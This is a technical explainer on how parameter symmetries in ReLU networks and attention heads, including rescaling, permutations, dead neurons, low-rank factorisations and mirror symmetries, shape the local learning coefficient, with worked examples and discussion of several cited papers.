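### Permutations and sign flips

Finite symmetries have no flat directions, so g = 0 and they also leave the gap unchanged. Swapping two neurons sends a solution to a separate point with the same λ. If the two neurons have identical weights, the swap sends the solution to itself. Such a solution can have a lower λ, but this is because weight can shift continuously from one neuron to its duplicate, which other solutions don't allow.

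The copies matter only if we integrate over all of weight space instead of a neighbourhood. A hidden layer with h neurons gives each solution at most h! copies, and *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry* (2023) multiplies these numbers across layers. If a solution has N copies and the prior weights them equally, together they contribute N times the integral around one copy. The free energy therefore falls by log N, and the coefficient of log n does not change. Varadarajan and colleagues also note that a finite group multiplies the integral by a constant and leaves λ unchanged.

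The constant can be as large as the whole complexity penalty, λ log n. Lau and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. Permuting the neurons within each layer can give up to (1,024!)² copies of each solution, and the logarithm of that number is about 12,156. The estimated LLC is about 1,000, so the penalty is about 11,000 for 60,000 images.

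The free-energy offset from symmetric copies cancels in most comparisons because any two solutions without duplicate neurons have the same number of copies. If one of them has a single pair of identical neurons, it has half as many copies, which changes its free energy by log 2, or about 0.7. The offset doesn't grow with the amount of data. With a thousand times more data, the penalty would be about 17,900, and the offset would still be 12,156. The LLC is also a local quantity, so distant copies don't enter its definition.

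Other measures show the same contrast between finite and continuous symmetries. Rescaling lowers the exponent in Deng and colleagues' covering bound, whereas permutations only divide the bound by the number of reorderings. *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference* (2022) compares an approximate posterior centred on one copy with a mixture over all copies. For permutations, the discrepancy lies between zero and the logarithm of the number of copies.

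### How large is the constant in practice?

Lau and colleagues do not calculate g/2 for the networks they trained, but the sizes they publish are enough to do so.

The MNIST network has 1,863,690 parameters, half of which is 931,845. Each of its 2,048 hidden neurons can be rescaled, so g/2 is 1,024, or about 0.11 per cent of half the parameter count. The softmax shift adds roughly another 512. If rescaling were the only source of degeneracy, λ would be 930,821. The estimates are about 1,000, so almost all of the gap must come from something else, which could be degeneracy particular to these solutions and this data, or error in the estimates.

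The rescaling term of 1,024 happens to be very close to the estimated λ. Subtracting it from λ would wrongly give a network that classifies digits almost perfectly a "corrected" complexity of about zero, or slightly negative.

Lau and colleagues trained this network 80 times with stochastic gradient descent and 80 times with entropy-SGD, which is designed to find solutions with low local free energy. As they had predicted, the LLC estimates were lower for entropy-SGD. If the rescaling orbits have their full 2,048 dimensions at both sets of solutions, rescaling cannot explain a true difference in λ between them.

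Their language model is a two-layer transformer with attention heads but no hidden layers of neurons. It has 3,355,016 parameters, a residual stream of width 256 and eight heads per layer. If the heads divide the width equally, each has k = 32, which agrees with the total parameter count. The model does not use RoPE, so each head has two full changes of basis, each with 32² = 1,024 dimensions. This gives 32,768 dimensions across the 16 heads, so g/2 is 16,384, which is about 1 per cent of half the parameter count (1,677,508).

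Rotations of the residual stream add about the same amount to the gap. With LayerNorm and a width of 256, they form a family of 32,385 dimensions, which adds about 16,200 if none of the normalisation gains is zero. Together, the two families account for about 2 per cent of half the parameter count. Lau and colleagues found that the LLC estimates for this model too were a tiny fraction of the parameter count, and that they varied little over ten training runs.

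## Which symmetries exist only at some parameter values?

In the networks that Lau and colleagues trained, symmetries that exist at every parameter value explain very little of the estimated gap between λ and half the parameter count. Symmetries that exist only at some parameter values could explain part of the rest. They also matter more in comparisons between solutions, because one solution can have them while another with the same architecture does not.

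The easiest place to study them is a ReLU network with one hidden layer and one output:

f(x) = c + q₁·ReLU(w₁·x + b₁) + … + q_h·ReLU(w_h·x + b_h)

Neuron i has incoming weights wᵢ, a bias bᵢ and an outgoing weight qᵢ, and c is the output bias. The neuron switches on at its activation boundary, where wᵢ·x + bᵢ crosses zero. This boundary is a point if x is a single number and a line if x has two coordinates. The network's function is straight except at the boundaries, where it can bend. Two networks that compute the same function must have bends in the same places, which severely limits how their weights can differ.

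### One hidden layer

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, lists everything that remains possible beyond permuting and rescaling neurons.

A neuron is degenerate if its outgoing weight is zero, because its incoming weights then have no effect on the network's output. It is also degenerate if its incoming weights are zero, because it then outputs the constant ReLU(b), which the output bias could supply instead.

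Two neurons can also share a boundary. If (w₂, b₂) is a positive multiple μ of (w₁, b₁), their joint contribution is (q₁ + μq₂)·ReLU(w₁·x + b₁). This depends on the outgoing weights only through q₁ + μq₂, so we can shift outgoing weight from one neuron to the other while keeping this sum fixed. Ramakrishnan points out that degenerate and duplicated neurons create the same freedom with almost any activation function, including tanh.

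Only one further symmetry is specific to ReLU, and it comes from the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. Choose some of the neurons and reverse the sign of all their incoming weights and biases. The output then falls by the sum of qᵢ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) over those neurons. If the vectors qᵢwᵢ add up to zero, x drops out of this sum and leaves only a constant, which we can add back through c. For example, x − 1 and −x − 1 have slopes that cancel and biases that add up to −2, so

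ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(−x − 1) + 2 = ReLU(−x + 1) + ReLU(x + 1)

Both sides equal 2 when x is between −1 and 1, x + 1 above that range, and −x + 1 below it. Between −1 and 1, neither neuron is active in the first form, while both are active in the second and their slopes cancel.

This orientation reversal moves the weights in a jump, so it creates no flat direction. In the example, both forms have λ = 5/2, provided the inputs extend past both kinks, because small changes to each form's seven parameters can alter the function in five independent ways. The other two directions are the rescalings. The constant in the volume law can still differ between the forms.

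### Two neurons doing the work of one

A preference for one solution over another can also come from such constants. Suppose that a network computes ReLU(w₁x) + ReLU(w₂x), with no other parameters, and that the target is ReLU(x). If the inputs are uniform between −√6 and √6, the mean squared error is

- (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² where neither weight is negative
- w₁² + (w₂ − 1)² where w₁ is negative and w₂ is not

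and the mirror image of the second formula applies when only w₂ is negative. (If both are negative, the error is at least 1.) The perfect solutions form the segment w₁ + w₂ = 1 from (0, 1) to (1, 0). At either end, one neuron is degenerate and the other does all the work. In between, the neurons share a boundary at x = 0 and weight can slide from one to the other.

Along the segment, the weights with loss below ε form a strip of width √(2ε). Past each end, they fill half a disc of radius √ε, which is wider than the strip. The valley therefore looks slightly wider at its ends, which suggests the posterior favours the one-neuron solutions.

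We can check this by measuring the near-optimal area inside a circle of radius r:

- around a point in the middle, about 2r√(2ε)
- around an end, about r√(2ε) + πε/2

For a fixed r, the near-optimal areas around an end and around the middle both shrink like √ε, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1 everywhere on the segment. The half-disc only adds a term that vanishes faster. Which point has more near-optimal area depends on the radius of the circle around it. Within radius √ε, an end has about 11 per cent more than the middle. Within a fixed radius, the middle eventually has twice as much as an end as ε shrinks, because the strip continues on both sides of it.

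### One function, several values of λ

The picture changes if the outgoing weights and all the biases can vary too. The network then has seven parameters. Let the target still be ReLU(x), with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. Here are four perfect solutions:

| Second neuron | Example | Functional dimension | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent on every input | ReLU(x) + 5·ReLU(x − 2) | 3 | 3/2 |
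| Same boundary as the first | ½·ReLU(x) + ½·ReLU(x) | 3 | 11/6 |
| Zero outgoing weight | ReLU(x) + 0·ReLU(x − ½) | 4 | 2 |
| Active on every input | ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x + 2) − 2 | 4 | 2 |

All four solutions compute the same function on these inputs, and their rescaling orbits have the same dimension. If rescaling were the only source of degeneracy, λ would be (7 − 2)/2 = 5/2. Each solution has a smaller λ because of a different parameter-dependent symmetry.

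The silent neuron is usually called a dead neuron. Small changes to any of its three weights leave it silent, so they don't change the loss. The loss then depends only on the first neuron's slope, its boundary, and the output bias, each of which contributes 1/2 to the learning coefficient.

In the row with a zero outgoing weight, the second neuron has its boundary at ½, but the function doesn't bend there, so we can move the boundary without changing the function. Changing the outgoing weight would make the function bend there, which is why λ is higher than for the dead neuron.

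A neuron that is active on every input adds a straight line to the function over the data. We can raise its bias and lower the output bias to match without changing the function there, which gives one flat direction besides the rescalings.

When the neurons share a boundary, shifting outgoing weight between them does not increase the error, but separating their boundaries does. If we move the boundaries a distance s apart and adjust the other weights to compensate as well as possible, the function changes only in a hump whose height and width are both proportional to s, so the mean squared error is proportional to s³. This cubic term contributes 1/3 to λ, and the three quadratic directions contribute 3/2. The term is cubic because ReLU has a kink. With a smooth activation function, the error would scale as s⁴ or a higher power.

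This row also shows that functional dimension does not determine λ. The loss grows quadratically in as many independent directions as the functional dimension, so λ is at least half that dimension. λ equals this lower limit for the dead neuron and exceeds it for the shared boundary.

### Three sources of freedom in larger layers

Dead neurons, always-active neurons and movable kinks are simple cases of broader patterns. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways a network's internal structure can leave its weights undetermined.

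Some symmetries exist only when the activations in a layer are linearly dependent, meaning that some fixed combination of them is zero on every training input. We can then add any multiple of that combination's coefficients to the incoming weights of a neuron in the next layer without changing its input on the training data. The simplest example is a dead neuron, whose activation is always zero. Two neurons that share a boundary are another example, because their activations are proportional.

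Another source is linear dependence between the gradients that training passes back to a layer. Changing the layer's inputs in the corresponding combination has no first-order effect on the output. The table's neuron with a movable kink is an example. Its outgoing weight is zero, so it receives no gradient.

The remaining source of these symmetries is a group of ReLUs that fire on exactly the same inputs. On those inputs the group acts like a linear layer, so we can mix the neurons with an invertible matrix and undo the mixing in the next layer. The matrix has to be close enough to the identity to leave the firing pattern unchanged. Neurons that are always active are the extreme case. In *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) calculate that, at typical weights, r always-active neurons add r² flat directions beyond rescaling if r is smaller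 than both the number of inputs and the number of outputs. Mixing accounts for r² − r of these, and trading each neuron's bias against the output biases accounts for the other r.

Bushnaq and colleagues don't regard their list as complete. They also distinguish symmetries, which preserve the function, from the directions the LLC counts, which only need to preserve the loss. Two different functions can have the same average error if neither fits perfectly. They therefore propose a "behavioral loss", the mean squared difference between a network's outputs and those of the original weights on the training data. Keeping every output the same is stricter than keeping the average loss the same, so the LLC calculated from the behavioral loss is at least as high as the ordinary LLC.

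### How later layers hide earlier ones

With more than one hidden layer, a later neuron can keep an earlier neuron's kink from appearing in the output. In ReLU(ReLU(x) − 1), the inner neuron has a kink at x = 0, but the outer neuron outputs 0 until x exceeds 1, so the output has no kink at 0. If we change the inner bias from 0 to t and the outer bias from −1 to −1 − t, the inner kink moves to −t, but the function is still ReLU(x − 1) as long as t is at least −1.

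With an output weight and an output bias, this network has six parameters. Subtracting the two rescalings alone would give λ = 2, and the hidden kink lowers it to 3/2. Both neurons are needed, because removing either would leave a constant function. The same compensation works after any small change to the weights, so the symmetry exists on a region of positive volume in parameter space, unlike the symmetries that require a weight to be exactly zero.

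Gegenfurtner and colleagues classify these possibilities for networks with two hidden layers, when the first has at least two neurons and no more neurons than there are inputs. Apart from a set of weights with zero volume, a network has symmetries beyond permutation and rescaling only if at least one of the following is true:

- Some second-layer neuron has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias. It is then dead, because the first layer's outputs are never negative.
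- Some second-layer neuron has only positive incoming weights and a positive bias, so it is always active.
- One first-layer neuron has positive weights to every second-layer neuron, and all the other second-layer weights and biases are negative. The second layer then hides that neuron's kink, as in the small example.

These conditions depend only on signs, so we can count how often they occur. If the layers have n₁ and n₂ neurons and every sign is equally likely, the share of weight settings with no extra symmetry is

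(1 − 2^(−n₁))^(n₂) − n₁·2^(−n₂(n₁+1))

This is about 53 per cent when both layers have two neurons, 85 per cent when they have five and 99 per cent when they have ten.

The classification does not extend easily to deeper networks. Gegenfurtner and colleagues construct three consecutive layers in which each neighbouring pair has only the standard symmetries, but the three together have additional ones. Checking a deep network two layers at a time can therefore miss some of its symmetries.

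### How common are they?

For one hidden layer, Ramakrishnan proves that weights with extra symmetries occupy zero volume, because they all satisfy at least one of a finite list of polynomial equations, such as qᵢ = 0. But the theorem assumes that inputs range over all of space. Real data are bounded, so a neuron's boundary may lie outside their range. With one input between −1 and 1, a ReLU neuron outputs zero for every input on a quarter of the (w, b) plane, as we saw earlier.

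In deeper networks, the set of parameters with extra symmetries has positive volume even when the inputs are unbounded. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, call any symmetry of a ReLU network beyond permutation and rescaling a "hidden symmetry". They say that the parameters with hidden symmetries also have positive volume in networks with one hidden layer, but Ramakrishnan's theorem rules this out for unbounded inputs. They describe two mechanisms besides dead neurons and kinks that a later layer conceals. In the first, two neurons in consecutive layers are never active at the same time, so the weight between them has no effect. In the second, a layer's activations all lie in a lower-dimensional subspace, so rotating the boundaries of the next layer's neurons can leave the network's function unchanged.

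They then estimated how often hidden symmetries occur in freshly initialised networks. For each architecture they drew 5,000 random weight settings, using a standard initialisation for the weights and small random biases. They estimated the functional dimension of each by counting the independent gradients of the output over a large sample of inputs. If it reached its maximum, the parameter count minus the number of hidden neurons, they took the network to have no hidden symmetries. The shares that reached the maximum were:

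| Depth | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| 6 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

Depth includes the output layer, so a network of depth 4 has three hidden layers. The number of inputs equals the width here. When Grigsby and colleagues kept five inputs and widened only the hidden layers, the share fell slightly, so width alone doesn't explain the increase along each row.

A finite sample of inputs can only undercount the independent directions, so the true shares could be somewhat higher. The researchers found that their conclusions did not depend on the sample size. The method detects only continuous symmetries, so it would miss orientation reversal. The link between full functional dimension and the absence of hidden symmetries is also partly conjecture.

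It isn't clear which mechanism is mainly responsible. In the wider, shallower networks, the functional dimensions clustered at values about one layer width apart. The researchers calculate that a dead neuron would lower the dimension by twice the width, and that a pair of neurons that are never active together would lower it by one. Neither matches the spacing, so they suspect hidden structure or low-dimensional activations. They also measured only networks with random weights, and leave the effect of training to future work.

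Phuong and Lampert published a theorem in 2020 about networks whose layers never get wider from input to output. Grigsby and colleagues describe it as showing that a set of weights with positive volume has only permutation and rescaling symmetries. People sometimes summarise it as saying this of almost all such networks, which seems to conflict with the results above. The sign count supports Grigsby and colleagues' reading. About 15 per cent of weight settings have hidden symmetries in a network with five inputs, two hidden layers of five neurons and one output, even though its layers never get wider.

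*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) extends the positive result to every architecture whose input and hidden layers have width at least two. Each has an open set of identifiable weights, meaning that any other weights that compute the same function differ from them only by permutation and rescaling. All these architectures can therefore reach the maximum functional dimension. "Most" in the title refers to architectures, not to weights. Architectures of this kind can also have open sets of weights with hidden symmetries, even though no smaller version of the network could compute the function.

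Grillo and Montúfar's proof reconstructs the weights from the boundaries where the function bends. A boundary from a later layer changes direction where it crosses one from an earlier layer, so the crossings show which layer each boundary belongs to. They build networks in which each boundary crosses every boundary from the neighbouring layers and no later layer hides the crossings. Small changes to the weights preserve this arrangement, so the identifiable set is open.

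Such geometric conditions alone are not quite enough. Ramakrishnan found a three-neuron network that satisfies the conditions used by Grigsby and colleagues but still has an orientation reversal:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ReLU(−x₁ − 1) + ReLU(−x₂ − 1) − 6 = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) + ReLU(x₁ + 1) + ReLU(x₂ + 1) − 10

The incoming weights on the left add up to zero and the biases add up to −4, which accounts for the change in the output bias. Grillo and Montúfar exclude such cancellations by adding a condition that almost all weights satisfy.

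### Why a rare symmetry affects nearby weights

Even when training favours a symmetry that exists only on a zero-volume set of weights, the weights will hardly ever land exactly on that set. If they miss it at all, λ takes the value for ordinary weights. But λ describes the limit as the tolerance goes to zero, and at any tolerance above zero, weights near the set can look the same as weights on it.

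Bushnaq and colleagues make this precise by leaving out the limit. They define a learning coefficient at tolerance ε as

λ(ε) = ε · d/dε log V(ε)

λ(ε) is the slope of log V(ε) plotted against log ε, and it can change as ε shrinks. One example is the loss c²w² + w⁴ with a small constant c. At large tolerances the quartic term dominates and λ(ε) is close to 1/4. At small tolerances the quadratic term dominates and λ(ε) approaches 1/2, the true λ. The crossover is around ε = c⁴, since the two terms are equal at w = c. The paper puts it at c^(1/4), apparently a slip. For c = 0.1, the crossover is at about 0.0001. Because n examples resolve losses down to about 1/n, it would take on the order of 10,000 examples for the quadratic term to matter.

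The same thing happens with two ReLU neurons that almost share a boundary. Suppose each has slope ½ and their kinks are 0.1 apart, in the middle of inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. If this is also the target function, λ = 5/2, because neither neuron is redundant. But replacing the two kinks with a single one halfway between them changes the function by a mean squared error of only 0.1³/96, or about 0.00001. With far fewer than 100,000 examples, one kink is barely distinguishable from two. At tolerances well above 0.00001, the near-optimal volume shrinks with an exponent close to 11/6, the value for an exactly shared boundary.

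How small the tolerance should be in practice is an open problem. For models trained on the same task from different random seeds, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest a tolerance comparable to variation between seeds.

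## When does an always-present symmetry fail to contribute a constant?

An always-present continuous symmetry adds the same g/2 to the gaps of two solutions only if their orbits have the same dimension g. The symmetry applies at every parameter value, but some of its transformations may leave a particular setting of the weights unchanged. These transformations form the stabiliser of that setting, and the orbit loses one dimension for each dimension of the stabiliser.

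A linear neuron with three inputs shows what can happen. It computes q(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃), and the target is zero. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have mean 0 and variance 1, the loss is q²(w₁² + w₂² + w₃²). Like a ReLU neuron, it can be rescaled without changing the function. The solutions fall into three groups:

- If q = 0 and some incoming weight is not zero, the loss grows quadratically in q alone, so λ = 1/2.
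- If the incoming weights are all zero and q is not, the loss grows quadratically in three directions, so λ = 3/2.
- If all four weights are zero, rescaling does nothing, the orbit is a single point, and λ = 1/2.

The last value is no higher than 1/2, even though the origin lacks the flat direction that rescaling provides everywhere else, because every ball around the origin also contains solutions from the first group. The near-optimal volume around those solutions shrinks like ε^(1/2), so the volume around the origin can't shrink faster. In general, λ at a solution cannot exceed λ at equally good solutions that lie arbitrarily close to it. Losing part of an orbit therefore doesn't have to raise λ, and often lowers it.

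In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, the rescaling orbit loses a dimension only when some neuron's weights are all zero. The orbit under rotations of the residual stream keeps its full dimension as long as the embedding matrix has full rank, since no rotation except the identity leaves such a matrix unchanged. The symmetry orbits of attention heads lose dimensions more easily, because a head can use fewer dimensions than it has.

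### Attention heads of lower rank

Varadarajan and colleagues, whose formula for a full-rank teacher appeared earlier, also calculate λ for a teacher whose query–key product has lower rank. Let d now be the model width and k ≤ d the head width. W_Q and W_K are both d × k, so there are 2dk trainable weights, and the scores depend on these weights only through C = W_Q W_Kᵀ.

As at full rank, every small change in C must alter the attention weights somewhere in the data. A change that only adds the same constant to all of a query's scores does not, because softmax cancels the constant. Varadarajan and colleagues stress that the architecture alone does not guarantee this condition. A head that reads directly from a LayerNorm with non-zero gains violates it, because some fixed weighted sum of the coordinates has the same value at every position. C can therefore change in a way that only adds the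 same multiple of that sum to all of a query's scores.

Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026), in *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation*, show that the learning coefficient λ can depend on what the data reveal. They study LoRA, whose two matrices have the same symmetry, and approximate the network's response to the LoRA update as linear. In one example, the update is a 2×2 matrix of rank 1 whose only non-zero entry is in the top left corner. If the data reveal all four entries, λ = 3/2. If they reveal all but one of the off-diagonal entries, λ = 1. If they reveal only the diagonal entries, λ is still 1, but the multiplicity rises to 2. The orbit is one-dimensional in every case.

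When the data do reveal every change in C, the loss near a solution lies between two constant multiples of the sum of squared errors in the entries of C, so we only need to find λ for that sum. If the teacher's matrix C has rank k, the orbit has its full k² dimensions, which gives the earlier formula, λ = (2dk − k²)/2.

Suppose instead that the rank r is below k. Varadarajan and colleagues consider the balanced factorisation, which splits each singular value of C evenly between the two matrices. The last k − r columns of both W_Q and W_K are then zero. A change of basis that mixes only these unused columns among themselves leaves the weights where they are. Such changes form a family of (k − r)² dimensions, so the orbit has only

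k² − (k − r)² = r(2k − r)

dimensions. The 2dk directions in weight space divide as follows:

- r(2d − r) regular directions change C to first order, and each contributes 1/2 to λ.
- r(2k − r) orbit directions leave C unchanged and contribute nothing.
- 2(d − r)(k − r) remaining directions make the unused columns non-zero. They can affect C only through the product of the unused part of W_Q with the unused part of W_K.

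The remaining directions are between regular and completely flat. Moving the unused part of one matrix leaves the loss unchanged while the unused part of the other is zero, but moving both raises the loss at fourth order. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is therefore zero along these directions. Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, prove that the rank of the Hessian at a local minimum is at most 2λ, and these directions are one reason the rank can be less than 2λ.

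### What the unused columns contribute

Let p = d − r and s = k − r. After a change of coordinates, the remaining directions are the entries of two p × s matrices, X and Y, and they add the sum of the squared entries of XYᵀ to the loss. Both matrices are zero at the solution.

One way to keep XYᵀ near zero is to let X have j directions of ordinary size. The rest of X must then be small, which imposes (p − j)(s − j) conditions, because that is how many independent conditions define the p × s matrices of rank j. Y must also be small in the j directions that X uses, which imposes another pj. The total is

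(p − j)(s − j) + pj = ps − j(s − j)

Each condition contributes 1/2 to λ. Solutions of this kind exist arbitrarily close to X = Y = 0 for every j from 0 to s, so λ there is no larger than the smallest of these values. The smallest occurs when j is half of s, or as near to half as a whole number can be, which reduces the total by ⌊s²/4⌋. (The brackets mean rounding down.)

Miki Aoyagi and Sumio Watanabe proved in 2005 that this value is exact, as part of a formula for the learning coefficient of any product of two matrices. Hayashi, Maeda and Esaki restate the full formula in *Singularities of Non-negative Matrix Factorization and their application to Bayesian inference* (2026). The formula gives the lowest λ in a region of weight space, but it also applies at the point X = Y = 0. Scaling both matrices by a factor t only multiplies the loss by t⁴, so a small ball around zero has the same exponent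 as a large one.

Adding the regular directions gives the general result of Varadarajan and colleagues:

λ = r(2d − r)/2 + [(d − r)(k − r) − ⌊(k − r)²/4⌋]/2

The multiplicity is 1 if k − r is even. If k − r is odd, two neighbouring values of j tie for the minimum and the multiplicity is 2.

For a small head with d = 4 and k = 2, there are 16 weights, and the formula gives:

| Rank r | Regular | Orbit | Remaining | λ | m | Subtracting k² |
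|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 3.5 | 1 | 6 |

In the last column, we subtract k² from the number of weights and halve the result, which is correct at full rank. This gives 6 every time, so the head appears equally complex whatever the teacher's rank.

Correcting only the orbit dimension moves the estimates even further from the true values. Subtracting 3 for rank 1 and 0 for rank 0, instead of 4, gives 6.5 and 8. As the rank falls, the lost orbit directions and many regular directions become remaining directions, which contribute much less than 1/2 each. At rank 0, the sixteen remaining directions contribute 3.5 in total, or about 0.22 each.

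In a head with d = 256 and k = 32, λ is 7,680 at rank 32, 5,856 at rank 16 and 3,968 at rank 0, so each unit of rank adds about 116. These differences reflect the function, since a lower-rank attention pattern is simpler in a definite sense. The symmetry family is the same at every rank, but its orbit contributes 512 to the gap at rank 32, 384 at rank 16 and nothing at rank 0. A correction that uses 512 at every rank would therefore be wrong at ranks 16 and 0.

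### One function, two values of λ

Varadarajan and colleagues calculate λ only for the balanced factorisation and the other points of its orbit. They note that if r is less than k, other pairs of matrices have the same product but non-zero unused columns that cancel each other, and they do not compute the LLC at those pairs.

When r = 0, the product C is zero, so the scores do not depend on the content of the text. For d = 4 and k = 2, λ = 3.5 if W_Q and W_K are both zero, as in the table. If instead W_Q has full rank and only W_K is zero, any change in W_K changes C to first order, and small changes in W_Q cannot cancel it. The loss therefore grows quadratically in the eight entries of W_K and is flat in the other eight directions, so λ = 8/2 = 4. The head computes the same function in both cases, but its LLC is 1/2 higher in the second.

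There are also solutions in between. Near factors of ranks a and b, Hayashi and colleagues show, the product can change to first order in da + db − ab independent ways if it is a d × d matrix. Any further dependence takes the form of a smaller product whose factors are both zero. Applying their count here gives the middle rows of this table:

| Rank of W_Q | Rank of W_K | Orbit dimension | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
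| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

In the third row, the two matrices use different columns, so their product is still zero. The solution with the largest orbit has the highest λ. Orbit dimension doesn't determine λ, since the first three rows have different orbits and the same λ.

Ferry and colleagues explain this pattern by proving that, among all pairs of matrices with a given product, λ is lowest when both matrices have the same rank as the product. They start from any other pair and apply a sequence of basis changes that brings it ever closer to an equal-rank pair. In the example, we can keep W_K at zero and shrink W_Q towards zero by rescaling. λ stays at 4 throughout because every point lies on the same orbit, but it drops to 3.5 at the limit, which lies outside the orbit.

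Muta and Imaizumi give closed formulas for three factorisations of the same matrix, which agree with the values 4 and 3.5. The differences can be larger when the product is not square. In one of their examples, a 10 × 3 matrix of rank 1 is the product of a 10 × 2 matrix and a 2 × 3 matrix. If the 10 × 2 matrix has full rank, a spare row of 3 entries in the 2 × 3 matrix must stay near zero, and λ = 7. If the 2 × 3 matrix has full rank, a spare column of 10 entries in the 10 × 2 matrix must stay near zero, and λ = 10.5.

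For the head with d = 256 and k = 32, the two extreme factorisations of the zero product have λ = 3,968 and λ = 4,096. The difference of 128 is about 3 per cent, but it is slightly more than the change in λ when the rank changes by one.

### When two neurons coincide

The orbits of a finite symmetry have no dimensions to lose, but λ can still be lower at weights the symmetry leaves unchanged. For example, when two neurons are identical, outgoing weight can be moved from one to the other without changing the network's output.

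The swap does not generate this slide. Sliding makes the two neurons' outgoing weights unequal, so swapping the neurons then changes the weights. The set of solutions with the extra freedom is therefore larger than the set where the two neurons are identical in every weight.

Ziyin (2024), in *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning*, describes swaps and several other symmetries as reflections in a mirror. The mirror of a swap is the set of weights at which the two neurons are identical. Reversing the signs of all the weights of a tanh neuron is also a reflection, and its mirror is the set at which those weights are all zero. The basis changes of an attention head include reflections too. One reverses the sign of the same column in both W_Q and W_K, and its mirror is the set at which both columns are zero. Ziyin notes that continuous symmetries favour weights on a mirror only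 because those symmetries include reflections.

Two weight settings that are reflections of each other across a mirror compute the same function, so the output does not change to first order when the weights move off the mirror at a right angle. If the activation function is smooth, the output changes at most like the square of the distance from the mirror, and if the network also fits the target perfectly, the loss grows at most like the fourth power. Each such direction therefore contributes at most 1/4 to λ instead of 1/2. If p directions are perpendicular to the mirror, λ at a perfect solution on it is at least p/4 below half the parameter count. For a swap, p is the number of weights belonging to one neuron.

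### Why training can end on a mirror

How much such states matter depends on how often training comes near them. Ziyin argues that training often does, because weight decay and gradient noise both attract the weights to mirrors.

Weight decay adds γ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, so moving a distance s away from the mirror adds a penalty of γs². Suppose the same move lowers the loss on the data by cs². If γ is greater than c, the move raises the total loss, and the weights stay on the mirror. Without the symmetry, a move could lower the data loss in proportion to s, which outweighs γs² when s is small. Weight decay would then pull the weights towards the mirror but not hold them exactly on it.

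Ziyin proves two versions of this. For any given weights off the mirror, strong enough weight decay makes the total loss lower at their projection onto the mirror. If the curvature of the data loss is also bounded from below, strong enough weight decay puts every minimum on the mirror.

So a network can end up with identical neurons even when the task doesn't require them. If a difference between two neurons doesn't improve performance on the task, c is zero and any amount of weight decay is enough to remove the difference. If it improves performance slightly, moderate weight decay can still remove it.

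The theorem doesn't establish that the weight decay used in practice is strong enough, and weak weight decay sometimes doesn't favor one solution over another. A ReLU neuron with incoming weight w and outgoing weight q produces a slope of wq, and the smallest value of w² + q² for a slope of a is 2a. If two aligned neurons share the slope, their smallest total is also 2a, however they divide it. Weight decay alone therefore doesn't favor one working neuron over two identical ones.

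Reaching a mirror also doesn't always lower λ. Ziyin gives the example

(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + γ(w₁² + w₂²)

With any weight decay γ > 0, the loss has its only minimum at w₁ = w₂ = 1/(2 + γ), so the two weights are equal. But without weight decay, every point in the valley w₁ + w₂ = 1 has λ = 1/2, including the point where the weights are equal.

### Gradient noise

Stochastic gradient descent computes each step from a small batch of examples. On the mirror, each example's gradient has no component pointing away from the mirror, so noise from batch sampling cannot move the weights off it. Close to the mirror, each step multiplies the distance s by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature of that batch's loss in the direction away from the mirror, including weight decay. In the long run, s shrinks if the average of log|1 − ηh| is negative.

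Suppose h is −1.2 for half of the batches and +1 for the other half. The average is −0.1, so the full loss falls as the weights move away from the mirror, and gradient descent on the whole dataset would leave it. With small batches and η = 0.1, one step on each kind of batch multiplies the distance by 1.12 × 0.9 = 1.008, so the weights slowly escape. With η = 0.5, the factor is 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8, and they collapse onto the mirror. The switch from escape to collapse happens at η = 1/6. When the average of h is negative, Ziyin's approximate condition for collapse is that η exceeds −2 times the average of h divided by the average of h². Here that threshold is 0.164, very close to 1/6.

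High learning rates, small batches and noisy labels therefore favour symmetric states, even those that are not minima of the loss. The calculation treats the directions separately and covers only weights already near the mirror. Ziyin and colleagues offer an intuition from physics for why noise should bring weights there from further away, which is that noisy systems tend to drift to where the noise is weak, and gradient noise is weaker at symmetric states. They acknowledge that this still lacks a formal treatment.

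Ziyin tested the theory in several settings. In linear regression, writing each coefficient as a product of two weights adds a rescaling symmetry. With this symmetry, solutions became sparser at higher learning rates, while ordinary regression never gave sparse solutions. In a 200-dimensional matrix factorisation without weight decay, stronger gradient noise led to lower-rank solutions. When Ziyin removed the symmetry by adding residual connections, the solutions always had full rank. These results are the most convincing because the effect depended on whether the symmetry was present.

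Ziyin also trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Blocks of neurons with highly correlated activity formed in the penultimate layer with weight decay but were rare without it. This fits the prediction, but correlated activity is weaker evidence than identical weights, because neurons with different weights can respond alike on the data.

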